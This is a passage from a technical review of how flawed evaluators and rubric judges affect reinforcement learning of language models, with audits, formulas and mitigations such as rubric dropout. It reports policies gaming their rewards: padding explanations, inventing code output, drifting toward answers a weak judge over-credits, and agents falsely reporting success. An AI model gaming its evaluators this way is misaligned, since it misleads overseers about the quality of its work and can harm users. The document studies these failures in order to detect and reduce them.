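The decisions come from executable access policies, which Arunkumar and colleagues call gates. A gate is a small program that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls. It reads ten features of a request, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains personal data, and applies an ordered list of rules. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to compute the decision for each one. The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision.

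A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal sufficient reason if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. Suppose the refund desk had a gate that takes six features as input and applies two rules: block refunds above 100 dollars unless a manager has approved them, and block refunds the customer hasn't agreed to. The rules ignore the other three features, which are the customer's city, her device and the time of day. The gate blocks a 150-dollar refund that the customer has agreed to but no manager has approved. The only minimal sufficient reason for that decision is the amount together with the missing approval.

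Precision $P$ is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall $Q$ is the largest share of any one such reason that the explanation cites. The exact reward combines them,

$$r^* = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q},$$

and subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. The table applies it to four explanations of the blocked refund, along with three of the flawed evaluators.

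| Features cited | Precision | Recall | Exact reward | Outcome-only | Sufficiency | Recall-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and approval | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amount | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| All six | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| None, only the decision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 0 |

The reward is exact only in measuring which features an explanation mentions. It detects mentions by matching fixed text patterns, so an explanation that names the right feature but misdescribes its role could probably still receive the full reward.

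### Seven flawed evaluators and an audit

The outcome-only evaluator checks whether the explanation states the right decision. The sufficiency evaluator holds the cited features fixed and computes how many of the possible requests would still get the same decision. The recall-only evaluator ignores precision. A noisy evaluator randomly flips each feature between cited and not cited, and a coarse one doesn't distinguish between related features. A stale evaluator uses a version of the gate with one rule missing. The last evaluator uses a language model, Claude Haiku, to determine which features the explanation cites, then applies the exact formula.

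Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues audited the evaluators on texts with known citations. Some texts gave the right reasons, some gave half of them, and some cited every feature. Others gave no reasons, only irrelevant ones, or the wrong decision. The audit measured selection error and the signed gap. Selection error is the probability that the evaluator prefers the worse of two texts with different exact rewards, with a tie counting as half an error. The signed gap is the evaluator's score minus the exact reward, averaged over the texts, so it is positive for an optimistic evaluator and negative for a pessimistic one.

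The four explanations above form six pairs. The sufficiency evaluator gives the best explanation the same score as the one citing all six features, which it scores above the one citing only the amount. Its selection error is therefore 1.5/6, or 0.25, and its signed gap is +0.30. The outcome-only evaluator scores all four explanations equally, so its selection error is 0.50.

Arunkumar and colleagues ran the audit on one gate and later on a sample of the training gates. The signed gaps below also come from that sample.

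| Evaluator | Selection error, one gate | Selection error, training gates | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.453 | +0.163 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.209 | +0.185 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.193 | +0.052 |
| Noise, 5 percent | 0.043 | 0.080 | −0.027 |
| Noise, 15 percent | 0.143 | 0.192 | −0.060 |
| Noise, 30 percent | 0.308 | 0.351 | −0.117 |
| Coarse | 0.030 | 0.036 | +0.020 |
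| Stale | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.066 | −0.083 |
| Language-model judge | not tested | 0.090 | −0.067 |

Both measures depend on the choice of texts. In the refund example, the sufficiency evaluator would have a selection error of zero if the explanation that cites everything were left out. The audit can therefore find only the flaws that its designers thought to test. The sign of the error can also change with the texts. The judge's scores were too low on the audit texts but too high on the model's own explanations at the start of training, when it gave them 0.884 and their exact reward was 0.731.

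### Padding, starvation and dilution

Arunkumar and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on example explanations, after which it had an exact reward of 0.731 on four gates kept out of training. They then ran 150 steps of group-relative training with each evaluator, comparing eight explanations of the same decision at each step. The table gives the exact reward after this training on 96 requests to those four gates. Paired figures come from two training runs.

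| Training reward | Final exact reward | Steps with no signal | Features cited, start to end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall-only | 0.692 | 75 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Outcome-only | 0.714 | 137 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Noise, 5 percent | 0.821 | 0 | 4.7 to 3.8 |
| Noise, 15 percent | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
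| Noise, 30 percent | 0.641 | 0 | 5.1 to 4.5 |
| Coarse | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 | 6.2 to 4.2, 4.0 to 5.4 |
| Stale | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 26 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

The policies trained on sufficiency learned to pad their explanations with irrelevant features. In the first run, the sufficiency score ended at 0.940 on the unseen gates, while the exact reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, and scored 1.00 for sufficiency but 0.55 for exact reward. The explanations became slightly shorter during training, so a developer watching for long explanations would have missed the problem. The recall-only run ended the same way, with a score of 0.974 from its own evaluator and an exact reward of 0.692.

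In outcome-only training, almost every explanation already stated the right decision. On 137 of the 150 steps, all eight explanations got full marks, so the policy learned nothing from those steps. The final exact reward of 0.714 is within sampling error of the starting value.

The noise did more harm than Arunkumar and colleagues suggest when they say it dilutes the signal. With ten features and a 15 percent chance of flipping each one, the evaluator misreads at least one feature in $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or 80 percent, of explanations. At 15 and 30 percent noise, the policies ended below their starting point and about as low as the ones that learned to pad. The results also depended on the optimizer. With an earlier version of the training code, which didn't limit the size of updates, a run with 15 percent noise collapsed to 0.083, and even a run on the exact reward fell to 0.401.

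The stale and coarse evaluators and the judge did little or no harm, because they mostly ranked explanations correctly. The stale evaluator's scores were far too low, but group-relative training depends only on how scores differ within a group. One coarse run ended 0.065 below the average for exact-reward training, outside the 0.05 margin that Arunkumar and colleagues set for calling an evaluator harmless. That margin is narrow for so few runs, since the two exact-reward runs differed by 0.067.

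The judge's good result comes from a single run, and its task was unusually easy. It only had to find which features an explanation mentioned, and the program already specified which of them mattered. A judge of an agent's steps usually has to work out both what the agent did and whether that was right.

### A formula for the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define an evaluator's damage as the average final reward from exact training, 0.871, minus the final exact reward of the policy it trained. For their 13 runs with flawed evaluators, they fit

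$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error on the training gates and $u$ is the share of steps that had a training signal. The constant $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic evaluators and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. They conclude that optimistic errors do 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of distortion, because a policy can learn to produce whatever the evaluator overrates. They advise developers who must choose to prefer a pessimistic evaluator.

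These 13 runs are weak evidence for that advice. The sufficiency evaluator and the one with 15 percent noise have nearly the same selection error, and they did nearly the same damage (0.204 and 0.232 for sufficiency, 0.193 and 0.223 for noise). The optimistic constant is larger mainly because the sufficiency runs had fewer steps with a signal. Fitting the same runs on selection error alone reverses the order, with constants of about 0.60 for optimistic evaluators and 0.76 for pessimistic ones.

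Multiplying by $u$ also treats a step with no signal as harmless, but damage includes improvement that the policy failed to make. A policy that never updated would stay at 0.731, which is a damage of 0.140, while the formula would predict zero. This probably explains why the formula predicts only 0.07 for the outcome-only run, where the damage was 0.158. Even in the first sufficiency run, about two thirds of the damage was missed improvement and one third was decline.

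### What held up in a second implementation

Arunkumar and colleagues then rewrote the training code in another framework and repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini, varying the initial fine-tuning, the numerical precision and the number of trained parameters. Sufficiency training again did damage in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The policies it produced again cited more features than those trained on the exact reward.

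The new runs also show more directly than the original ones that optimistic errors do more damage than pessimistic ones. In two pairs of runs with matching settings, the sufficiency evaluator caused damage of 0.083 and 0.093, while 15 percent noise caused 0.018 and 0.012, although their selection errors were similar. The recall-only evaluator caused damage of 0.122. The fitted constants were 0.565 for optimistic evaluators and 0.175 for pessimistic ones, a ratio of 3.2 with a 95 percent interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The direction of the difference therefore held up, but its size remains very uncertain.

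The amount of damage did not replicate. Sufficiency training lowered the score by between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new runs, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original ones. For the first new sufficiency run, the original formula predicted a drop of 0.311, but the actual drop was 0.084. Changing the numerical precision or the number of trained parameters did not explain the difference. With settings matched to the original, about half of the difference comes from the comparison run, where training on the exact reward reached only 0.797 instead of 0.871.

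They also tested the original models on five real access policies. The model trained on sufficiency still padded its explanations, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its combined score of 0.779 was still the highest of the six models, but the differences between models were within sampling error. Real policies often have few irrelevant features to cite, so even an exactly computed score can fail to reveal padding. When they trained on real policies, the task was so easy that the exact reward gave no signal on 85 of 150 steps, and no evaluator did measurable damage.

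The policies in these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters because an 8-billion-parameter model did not fit in the available memory. Each explanation also stood alone and had no later consequences, so the results provide little evidence about long agent trajectories, where an early mistake changes the situations the agent faces later.

### How much random error training can tolerate

If errors are random, theory predicts that training can tolerate a great many of them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse group-relative training with an evaluator that accepts or rejects each answer. Let $J$ be the probability that it accepts a good answer minus the probability that it accepts a bad one. The expected advantage of a good answer over a bad one is

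$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{good}] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{bad}] = \frac{J}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, the policy improves, and noise only slows it down. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts, and if $J$ is negative, it gets worse. Experiments on Python tasks showed the predicted change of direction at zero.

When an evaluator compares a good answer with a bad one, and ties count as half an error, its selection error is $(1-J)/2$. An evaluator that accepts 80 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones has a $J$ of 0.5 and a selection error of 0.25. The theory therefore predicts that training works whenever the selection error is below 0.5. The sufficiency evaluator's selection error is 0.208, yet the policy trained against it got worse. The policy can cause this evaluator's errors at any time by citing more features,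 so they aren't random.

Real training also stops after a limited number of steps, so slower learning can mean a worse policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports results from Rad and colleagues' experiments. Policies scored 20.8 without noise. At a $J$ of 0.3, they scored 16.0 when the evaluator's errors were mostly rejecting good answers and 14.6 when they were mostly accepting bad ones. The difference is small, but it is further evidence that optimistic errors are somewhat worse.

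The effect of random noise also depends on what it corrupts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short programs and corrupted the test results. Reversing the results for a whole group of attempts changed the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability $p < 1/2$, the average advantage is multiplied by $1-2p$ and keeps its direction. At 20 percent noise, the final score was within 1 point of the score without noise, and the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

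Reversing the results of individual attempts did more harm than whole-group noise, because it scrambles the ranking within a group. At 10 percent noise, the best score was 86.4, compared with 89.1 for whole-group noise and 90.0 without noise, though only two runs reversed individual results. Arunkumar and colleagues corrupted individual features within each explanation, which may be why 15 percent noise was so harmful in their original runs.

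Real evaluators' errors are partly correlated within a group of attempts. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines this in 24,998 groups of eight attempts from real models. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between an evaluator's errors within groups of eight, though some of it may arise because certain problems are harder to check.

Errors also do more damage when they stay the same throughout training. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined mathematics problems that earlier researchers had used to show that models can learn from entirely wrong answer keys. At least 16 percent of the "wrong" answers were right. After these were removed, models trained on the wrong keys scored 9 points lower on a standard test than models trained on correct ones, and no better than models rewarded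 just for formatting their answers properly. Zhu and Kang also found mistakes in 372 of 600 human-written examples of database queries. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage from an evaluator's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find one and trigger it repeatedly. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies used a Qwen model, and they found no study of how evaluator errors affect training on long agent tasks.

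Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that the effect on training depends greatly on which error the evaluator makes. They trained models on arithmetic with an evaluator that accepted every correct answer and any answer containing a certain word. Without the flaw, accuracy reached 85.6 percent. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent, because the model added the word and mostly kept its correct working. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, because the model started to write code that it couldn't run and to invent the output.

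They explain the difference with a measure called conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under correct rewards. A common trigger leads to collapse if its conditional advantage is negative and to a plateau if it is positive. A low initial error rate does not guarantee a good policy. An evaluator that accepted wrong answers only on one side of the true value made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it trained worse policies.

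A policy can also learn to exploit an error when the evaluator rewards correct answers just as highly. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. They assume that the evaluator accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. The hacked share $q$ of accepted answers grows when

$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

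Here $\bar{s}_G$, $\bar{s}_H$ and $\bar{s}_N$ are the directions in which changing the policy's parameters makes correct, hacked and rejected answers more likely. In the simplest case, the policy chooses among three answers, one of each kind, and can adjust each separately. The first term is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so hacks gain on correct answers only if they are already more common. In a language model the answers share parameters. If an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours hacks even more, the first term is positive and hacks can spread while they are rare. Padding may work this way, since learning to mention the features that matter could also make the model more likely to mention those that don't.

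Moya and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The evaluator checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of training, the evaluator accepted 99.4 percent of the answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The hint made the evaluator's error unusually easy to exploit.

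When an evaluator accepts some wrong answers, a developer provably can't detect the errors from the training record alone, even with access to every answer, score and gradient. The record would be identical if those answers were right, because the evaluator would give them the same scores. Collecting more scores from the same evaluator doesn't help. This is a particular concern for agents, because human checks of models' labels show that models tend to mark wrong steps as correct.

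Detecting the errors requires information from outside the evaluator. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted answers against the truth and adjusted training to make the wrong ones less likely. Accuracy rose to 95.2 percent, close to the 97.2 percent they reached by checking every accepted answer. For most agent tasks, no program can make these checks, so people or a panel of stronger judges must make them.

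## Auditing rubric rewards with a panel of stronger judges

When no program can compute the right score, stronger models can regrade the same work. If they reject much of what the training judge accepted, the policy has probably learned to satisfy that judge without doing better work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran this check throughout training with a panel of three frontier models. Their policies answered medical and science questions, and the judges graded each answer as a whole.

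### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt has its own weighted rubric. In each domain, GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards for one run and GPT-OSS-120B for another. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 never supplied rewards. All the judges applied the same rubrics under the same instructions, so any gap between the training reward and the panel's score comes from differences between the judges.

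On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1 percent of criteria in both domains. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9 percent in medicine and 75.8 percent in science. Most of its errors were wrongly credited criteria, which did more harm than wrong rejections in the experiments with exact rewards. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8 percent of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4 percent.

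The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge with about 3,200 expert labels per domain, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored within the panel's range, at 80.2 and 80.1. The expert labels therefore support trusting the panel over GPT-4o-mini, but not over GPT-OSS-120B.

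### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues compare each checkpoint with the one 25 training steps earlier. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not before, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With $w_k$ as the criterion's weight,

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

This is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects. Here is a made-up case with ten criteria.

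| Criteria | Training judge before | Training judge now | Panel | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Credits | Credits | Any verdict | Ignored |
| 4–5 | Rejects | Credits | All accept | New, correct |
| 6 | Rejects | Credits | Two reject, one accepts | New, not counted as incorrect |
| 7–8 | Rejects | Credits | All reject | New, incorrect |
| 9–10 | Rejects | Rejects | Any verdict | Ignored |

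Five credits are new and two of them are incorrect, so with equal weights the rate is 40 percent. A majority vote would have made it 60 percent. If criterion 7 had a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, the rate would be 4/7, or 57 percent.

The rates below come from 300 test prompts in each domain.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39 to 65 percent | Rose from 63 to 75 percent |
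| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21 percent, no upward trend | 19 to 28 percent, no upward trend |

Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had results similar to the first policy's when GPT-4o-mini judged their medical answers. Their rates started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Some of the rise could occur without any new exploitation. Once a policy stops improving, it deserves few new credits, but a noisy judge's verdicts still vary on answers that are no better, and every change in the policy's favour counts as a new credit. Random variation wouldn't raise the average training reward, however, and that reward kept rising under GPT-4o-mini. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36.

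HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provides a check from outside the panel. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the policy trained by the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper's text gives the loss as a quarter, which doesn't match its table.) The policy trained by the strong judge peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training with the weak judge was still better than no training, but the second half of the run didn't improve the policy.

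Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because one panel member's approval is enough to clear a credit. That holds only if the panel is no stricter than people. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) examined 65 disagreements between their system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and human labels. In 48 of them, the system's reading of the criterion was stricter than the annotators'. If the panel is also stricter than people, then people would have given some of the credits it marked incorrect. This matters most for the low rates under GPT-OSS-120B.

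Researchers who deliberately add a flaw to a judge's scores can measure its effect without deciding which judge is right. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for features such as self-praise to a judge's scores. In six of eight settings, the reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

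### Three recurring errors

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. One of the paper's sample criteria requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table uses invented answers to show how a judge might wrongly credit that criterion.

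| Error | Share | Answer that a judge might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass," with no mention of dilution |
| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | "A lower blood count is normal in pregnancy," from which the judge infers the reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Pregnancy changes the blood in several ways" |

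In most cases of the last type (21.1 of the 29.4 percent), the answer matched only the topic. In the rest, the judge accepted a related but different concept. The grading instructions explicitly required every judge to credit a criterion only if the answer met all of its parts, so the most common error violated them.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the difficulty of applying rubrics rather than from weaknesses specific to one model. That is plausible, though most mixes would look similar with categories this broad. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, and its descriptions are based on the assumption that the panel was right.

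A developer doesn't always need to pay for the judge that agrees best with a panel. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained policies on medical, legal and financial rubrics with up to 12 different judges, then graded the policies with three frontier models. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with those models more than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it scored 0.37 on medical questions, compared with 0.46 for the one trained with Grok. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, scored on average within 0.01 of those trained with the best judge. Training with a very weak judge left the smallest policy well below its untrained score. Agreement may be an imperfect guide because a scoring error shared by every answer to a prompt doesn't affect group-relative training.

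### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly can reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. To separate this problem from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against those of the original model, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it did not.

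On a seven-point scale, the panel's ratings without the rubric changed as follows.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the second. The answers nearly tripled in length and made more false claims.

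But the instructions for judging without a rubric put long answers at a disadvantage. The panel was told to score a response that listed many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one, and two of the five qualities it had to rate were conciseness and relevance. People might have weighed the number of items against accuracy differently, but they weren't asked to judge.

The decline was smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 above. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but that can't explain the smaller drop in ratings given without any rubric. A likelier reason is that the policy's answers to HealthBench prompts grew much less, to 1.7 times their original length.

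A panel that applies the rubric can't detect missing requirements, because it works from the same incomplete list. It also can't detect requirements that shouldn't be there, which *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls phantom criteria. Web-Shepherd's invented checklist items are an example.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. The policy first writes an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with the rubric $R$ in view. The method then computes how probable that answer is under the same policy with and without the rubric:

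$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, R)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer averages −0.50 with the rubric and −0.80 without it, the gap is −0.30. As the policy learns to write such answers unprompted, the gap moves towards zero. If it stops moving or widens again, the policy has probably stopped learning what the rubric asks for, even if the training reward is still rising.

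Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise and level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap was at its best within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weak judge, the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run, long after the panel's score did.

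In these runs, a developer would have gained little by stopping training on time. For the medical policies of three sizes trained with the weak judge, the panel scored the checkpoint with the highest training reward 0.45 to 1.81 percentage points below the best checkpoint. It scored the checkpoint chosen by the gap at most 0.13 points below the best.

The signal also depends on the policy doing much better when it can read the rubric. On medical questions, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric, about twice the best score that any checkpoint of the weak-judge run reached without it. An agent may not have this advantage, since a rubric can require it to find the right order without including the order's location. The signal also can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric, because it only measures closeness to that rubric.

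### Hiding criteria during training

Mahmoud and colleagues diagnose the problem but don't test a remedy. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step, so that the policy can't count on any one criterion being there. The reward becomes

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k},$$

where $c_k$ is the training judge's verdict on criterion $k$ and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped. All 16 answers to a prompt face the same kept criteria, because group-relative training would otherwise compare answers graded on different tests. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method costs nothing extra.

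They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a single stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policies' answers to separate medical and science benchmarks. The table shows the average score Sonnet gave late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and questions | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
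| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest policy gained 7.0 points on science, which is substantial. The medical gains are doubtful because almost every figure comes from one training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped, which Yang and colleagues trained twice. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. This 3.1-point difference between runs with identical settings is larger than the 2.0-point medical gain at 8 billion parameters.

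Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On science questions, the largest policy lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Late in training, GPT-4o-mini still credited 29.5 percent of the science criteria against the stronger judge's verdict, compared with 37.3 percent without dropout. Peak scores were similar, at 69.8 and 67.5, so dropout mainly helps developers who can't afford a stronger judge to pick the best checkpoint. Dropping about 60 percent of the criteria was too much, and the medical score fell to 27.7, slightly below the score without dropout.

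Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore group similar criteria and drop each group as a unit. This version scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six settings. But the 2.8-point lead, for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, comes from one pair of runs, and ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the other pair.

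### From whole answers to an agent's steps

Both main studies grade whole responses, and neither trains an agent. Applying their findings to steps is an inference, but similar versions of the three errors can arise at the refund desk. An example criterion is "Before issuing a refund, the agent names the amount and gets a clear yes."

| Error | What the agent does (hypothetical) | Why a judge might credit the step |
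|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound criterion | Asks "Shall I refund you?", gets a yes and pays, without naming the amount | The customer agreed |
| Treating unstated content as stated | Pays without asking | The customer wanted a refund, so she must have agreed |
| Matching only the topic | Writes "We confirm refunds before paying" and pays at once | The message is about confirmation |

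An agent could learn any of these habits from a judge that rewards them. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns of a similar trick in coding, where an agent can rerun the same test command several times to satisfy a criterion that asks for repeated attempts to fix a problem. The method adds coded checks that only subtract reward for such repetition, so the agent can't gain reward from the checks.

No published study seems to have audited an agent's step rewards with a panel of stronger judges during training, but a few have done something close. Gandhi and colleagues, in the DRACO experiments, had the policy regrade 60,689 verdicts that GPT-5.4 had given on agents' trajectories. The two models agreed on 89.4 percent, though a judge that passed everything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 on 72.0 percent. GPT-5.4 was also the only reference. Xie and colleagues checked their judge's verdicts and step choices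 by hand at different points in training, but they worked on mathematics. *OmniStepBench* (2026) sends suspicious positive scores for agents to a second judge from another model family, which can cancel them, but it does this in a benchmark rather than in training.

Step rewards can diverge from success. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained on both its outcomes and a judge's scores for individual turns. After the 30th update, the turn scores kept rising while the outcome reward fell. One suggested explanation is that the agent used up its turns inspecting and reflecting, which the judge favoured. If so, the judge may have scored each turn correctly, and the fault was in a reward that did not penalise extra turns. A panel regrading those turns against the same criteria would then have found nothing wrong. Reducing the weight of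 the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 brought the agent back to about the level of outcome-only training on three kinds of task, and above it on a fourth.

Judges of agents also need the right evidence, and using a stronger model doesn't guarantee that they have it. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults, such as false reports of success, in 637 recorded attempts by a personal assistant and paired each with a clean version. All the judging systems ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two existing systems caught 74 and 84 percent of the faults when they could read the full record of actions, with false alarms on 7 and 13 percent of the clean versions. Sanayei and colleagues' own system, which checks each claim against the record and the final state of the environment, caught 97 percent with 2 percent false alarms. When a tool call had silently failed to change anything, the two existing systems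 flagged the clean versions more often than the faulty ones. If the refund tool failed this way and the agent reported success, three frontier judges could all accept the report even though no refund was made.

Developers also have to repeat the audit as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that correctly rejected 68 percent of wrong answers at first but only 17 percent when a stronger model wrote them. The exploitation rate compares verdicts on the same prompt and criterion at two checkpoints, which is harder for agents than for whole answers because an agent's third step at one checkpoint may have nothing in common with its third step at the next. Developers could save a fixed set of histories, such as the moment when the agent has found the bottle, and ask each checkpoint for its next action. This would keep the criteria comparable but miss new situations that the trained policy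 reaches. Regrading complete attempts would cover those situations but take many more judge calls. If each judge grades all the criteria for an answer or step in one call, a panel of three needs 900 calls per checkpoint for 300 answers and 18,000 for 300 attempts of 20 steps each.
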